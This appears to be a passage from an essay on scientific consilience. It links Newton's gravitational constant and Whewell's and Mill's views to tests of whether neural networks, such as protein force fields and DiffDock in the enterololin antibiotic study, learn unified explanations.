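GM = gR² ≈ 3.98 × 10¹⁴ m³/s²

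GM = 4π²r³/T² ≈ 4.02 × 10¹⁴ m³/s²

Here R is the radius of the Earth, r is the distance to the Moon and T is the time the Moon takes to orbit the Earth. The values differ by about 1%, mostly because the second formula ignores the Moon's mass.

Newton's theory uses the same constant for the apple and the Moon, so once we set it from the apple's fall, we can't adjust it to fit the Moon. With a separate constant for each, anyone could fit both. The comparison can still fail for reasons outside the theory. Whewell recounts that Newton's first calculation had the Moon falling 13 feet where the theory required 16, and that Newton put the idea aside. The usual explanation is that he used too small a figure for the size of the Earth.

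Mill, in *A System of Logic*, was as sceptical of Whewell's argument for the ether as he was of the special value of prediction. Like Duhem after him, he argued that rival hypotheses, including some that nobody has thought of, may explain the same facts. He added that if light already resembles waves in an elastic fluid in many respects, one more resemblance is not surprising. Mill turned out to be right about the ether. His argument is less effective against the wavelength, because the measurements from shadows and thin films would agree only by coincidence unless something about light repeats at that length. But he was also right that a theory can resemble nature in several respects without being true, which matters for networks.

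### Why consilience is hard to find in a network

GM appears explicitly in Newton's equations, but a network may not contain it, and if it does, nobody can point to the weights that hold it. Liu and colleagues could read force from their orbit networks only because they already knew to look for it.

Testers who know how two classes of facts should be connected can avoid this problem by changing one and checking whether the other changes too. They could fine-tune a network on an imaginary world in which the Moon goes round 10% faster at the same distance, which would require the Earth to be 21% heavier, and then ask it for the acceleration of a falling apple. If the network uses one quantity for both the Moon and the apple, the acceleration it predicts should also rise by 21%. If it has learned separate rules for them, its prediction should stay the same. This test is of little use for a new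 theory, because testers must already know the connection.

A large model trained on every class of facts has accommodated all of them, so its accuracy doesn't show that it explains them in a unified way. It may contain a separate assumption for each class, like the "fits" and "sides" in Newton's theory of light, and its outputs could be just as accurate. If it is a language model, its training text probably also includes accounts of Perrin's agreeing estimates of Avogadro's number. To test such a system for consilience, researchers have to keep a class of facts out of its training.

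### The frozen-representation test

One test works even when nobody knows what quantity to look for:

1. Researchers train a network on one class of facts only.
2. They freeze the network, so that its weights can no longer change.
3. They give it cases from another class and record its internal representation of each one.
4. They train a second, smaller network to predict the new facts from those representations.
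5. As a baseline, they train a network from scratch on the same new facts.
6. They compare the two on cases that neither has seen.

If the version with the frozen representation is clearly better, the original network may have learned something from one class of facts that is also useful for the other. This result is more informative than similarity between two models' representations, which Edamadaka and colleagues found even where the models predicted badly.

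The test is weaker than Whewell's because he required a theory to explain the new class "of itself and without adjustment", and training the smaller network is an adjustment. Perrin had nothing to adjust once he had a value for N. Researchers can measure how much adjustment a network needs by repeating the test with progressively fewer examples. A representation that works after ten examples is more impressive than one that needs 100,000.

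### From atomic forces to magnetic resonance

Bojan, Vedula and colleagues (2025) carried out a test of this kind in *Representing local protein environments with machine learning force fields*. A machine learning force field is a network that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. Researchers train it on quantum-mechanical calculations, in this case mostly for small molecules.

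The new class of facts came from nuclear magnetic resonance. In a magnetic field, an atom's nucleus responds to radio waves of a particular frequency. The electrons around it change this frequency slightly, and chemists record the change as a chemical shift:

chemical shift = 10⁶ × (ν − ν₀) / ν₀

where ν is the frequency of the nucleus and ν₀ that of the same kind of nucleus in a reference compound. The result is in parts per million. None of the force fields had learned to predict chemical shifts.

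The researchers used 1,048 proteins with measured shifts, 823 for training and 225 for testing, after filtering out proteins with similar sequences. AlphaFold 2 supplied the structures. The researchers put each amino acid, along with all its neighbours within 5 ångströms, through a frozen force field. They then trained a smaller network to predict each atom's shift from the force field's representation of that atom. For comparison, they trained a network from scratch on atom types and coordinates. They also tried representations from ESMFold, which predicts protein structures with a language model trained on amino-acid sequences, and ran UCBShift, a leading program for predicting shifts.

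| Atom | Frozen force field (MACE) | Trained from scratch | ESMFold | UCBShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 1.642 | 3.174 | 1.986 | 1.891 |
| Central carbon | 0.584 | 1.753 | 0.667 | 0.653 |
| Carbonyl carbon | 0.744 | 1.517 | 0.876 | 0.827 |
| Hydrogen on nitrogen | 0.300 | 0.528 | 0.365 | 0.324 |
| Hydrogen on central carbon | 0.180 | 0.405 | 0.203 | 0.165 |

The figures are average errors in parts per million. The MACE force field had at most about half the error of the network trained from scratch. It also had a lower error than UCBShift on every atom in the table except the last.

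This is a good result, but the network trained from scratch was too easy a baseline. It received raw coordinates, which change when the protein rotates, although the chemical shifts do not. MACE's representation stays the same by design, so some of its advantage may come from that design and not from anything it learned about forces. The obvious control is a frozen copy of MACE with random weights, which Bojan and colleagues did not include.

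The other comparisons also make the result harder to interpret. ESMFold learned from sequences and structures, not from quantum-mechanical forces, yet it came fairly close to MACE. To do well, a representation may only need to describe accurately which atoms are nearby and how they are arranged. *Universal neural network potentials as descriptors* (2024) provides similar evidence. It used pretrained force fields to predict the magnetic shielding of carbon atoms in small molecules, and they did no better than SOAP and FCHL, two hand-designed descriptions of atomic arrangements. On proteins, however, a different hand-designed description did much worse than MACE, with an error of 2.877 for nitrogen.

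Bojan and colleagues also checked whether the predictions made physical sense. The amino acid phenylalanine contains a flat ring of atoms that affects the shifts of nearby nuclei. The ring looks the same after half a turn, so the shifts should repeat. MACE's predictions repeated, and the ring's influence weakened smoothly with distance, becoming negligible beyond about 7 ångströms. UCBShift's predictions did not repeat, and they gave the ring a small influence more than 20 ångströms away. MACE's design guaranteed the repetition, because the model treats identical atoms as interchangeable and so receives the same input after half a turn of a symmetrical ring. The design also ruled out any influence at 20 ångströms, because the model's input did not include atoms that far away. The smooth weakening at shorter distances is better evidence, since the design did not guarantee it.

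Another result suggests that what a force field learned does matter. The researchers used the frozen representations to predict how readily certain amino acids give up a hydrogen ion, which depends on the electric charges around them. AIMNet, which was trained on charges as well as energies, was the best force field for this. Its average error for glutamic acid was 0.265 units of acidity, compared with 0.306 for MACE and 0.518 for a network trained from scratch. But the target values came from another computer program. The magnetic resonance results are a better test because those shifts were measured in experiments, so errors in the calculations used to train the force fields could not have affected them.

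Users can also identify unfamiliar cases with the frozen representation. Bojan and colleagues scored each atom's surroundings by how closely their representation resembled those of the training examples. Errors were larger for surroundings with low scores, so users could treat the score as a rough measure of confidence without knowing what the representation contains.

### Enterololin

The antibiotic enterololin is an example of how the looser kind of consilience can work with an opaque model. The drug suppresses a group of gut bacteria linked to Crohn's disease but leaves most others alone, according to MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria*. Jon Stokes's group at McMaster University in Canada found it by testing about 11,000 molecules to see which stopped the bacteria from growing, but this test didn't show how the drug worked.

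The researchers then used DiffDock, a generative AI model from MIT that predicts how small molecules attach to proteins. It predicted that enterololin attaches to LolCDE, a group of proteins that helps to move fatty proteins towards the bacterium's outer membrane. Digital Watch's *MIT AI reveals how antibiotic targets Crohn's bacteria* lists three kinds of experiment that supported the prediction:

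- **Resistant mutants.** The researchers let bacteria evolve resistance to the drug and looked for the mutations responsible, which were in the genes for LolCDE.
- **Gene expression.** They sequenced the bacteria's RNA to see which genes became more or less active when the drug was present.
- **Gene knockdown.** They used CRISPR to reduce the amount of LolCDE. If the drug blocks LolCDE, bacteria with less of it should be easier to kill.

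The mutants are the strongest evidence. *E. coli* has more than 4,000 genes, and resistance could have arisen in many of them, whatever DiffDock had predicted. RNA sequencing also covers every gene, but its results are easier to interpret as support for an expected answer, because many drugs that damage the bacterial surface cause similar stress. The knockdown tested only the target the researchers already had in mind. Its result also has another possible explanation, since a bacterium short of LolCDE has a weaker outer membrane and might let in more of any drug.

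Suppose each of the three experiments would support LolCDE 80% of the time if it is the target. If it isn't, suppose the mutations would still support it 2% of the time and each of the other two experiments would do so 30% of the time. The likelihood ratios are then 40, 2.7 and 2.7, and their product is about 280. But if the two weaker results always occur together, because both reflect a damaged surface, they count as one result and the product falls to about 107. The case for LolCDE would still be strong, mostly because of the mutants. All three experiments also used the same compound, so if an impurity was the real antibiotic, all three results could be misleading.

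It is less clear how much credit DiffDock deserves. *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials*, a review, reports that Stokes's group was already looking for more drugs that act on this pathway after finding one called abaucin. The growth test could not have favoured LolCDE, because it selected molecules that stopped bacteria from growing by any means. But if the researchers already suspected LolCDE, the prediction was less surprising than a correct choice from hundreds of essential proteins would have been. One success is also weak evidence of how often DiffDock is right. In ContagionLive (2025), Stokes says that scientists cannot assume such models are right, but that the prediction meant his group did not have to guess which experiments to do next.

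The researchers could test DiffDock's output without understanding how the model produced it, because the output was a definite claim about one drug and one group of proteins. But they had to understand bacteria well enough to know what else should happen if the claim was true. Biologists could not have tested a network's frozen representation in this way, because it contains no such claim.

Researchers could bring the case closer to Forster's account by measuring how strongly enterololin binds to purified LolCDE from normal bacteria and from several resistant mutants. If a mutation weakens binding eightfold, the dose needed to stop that mutant should rise roughly eightfold, provided that the mutation changes nothing else. A match between the changes in binding and dose across several mutants would be hard to explain if the drug worked in some other way.
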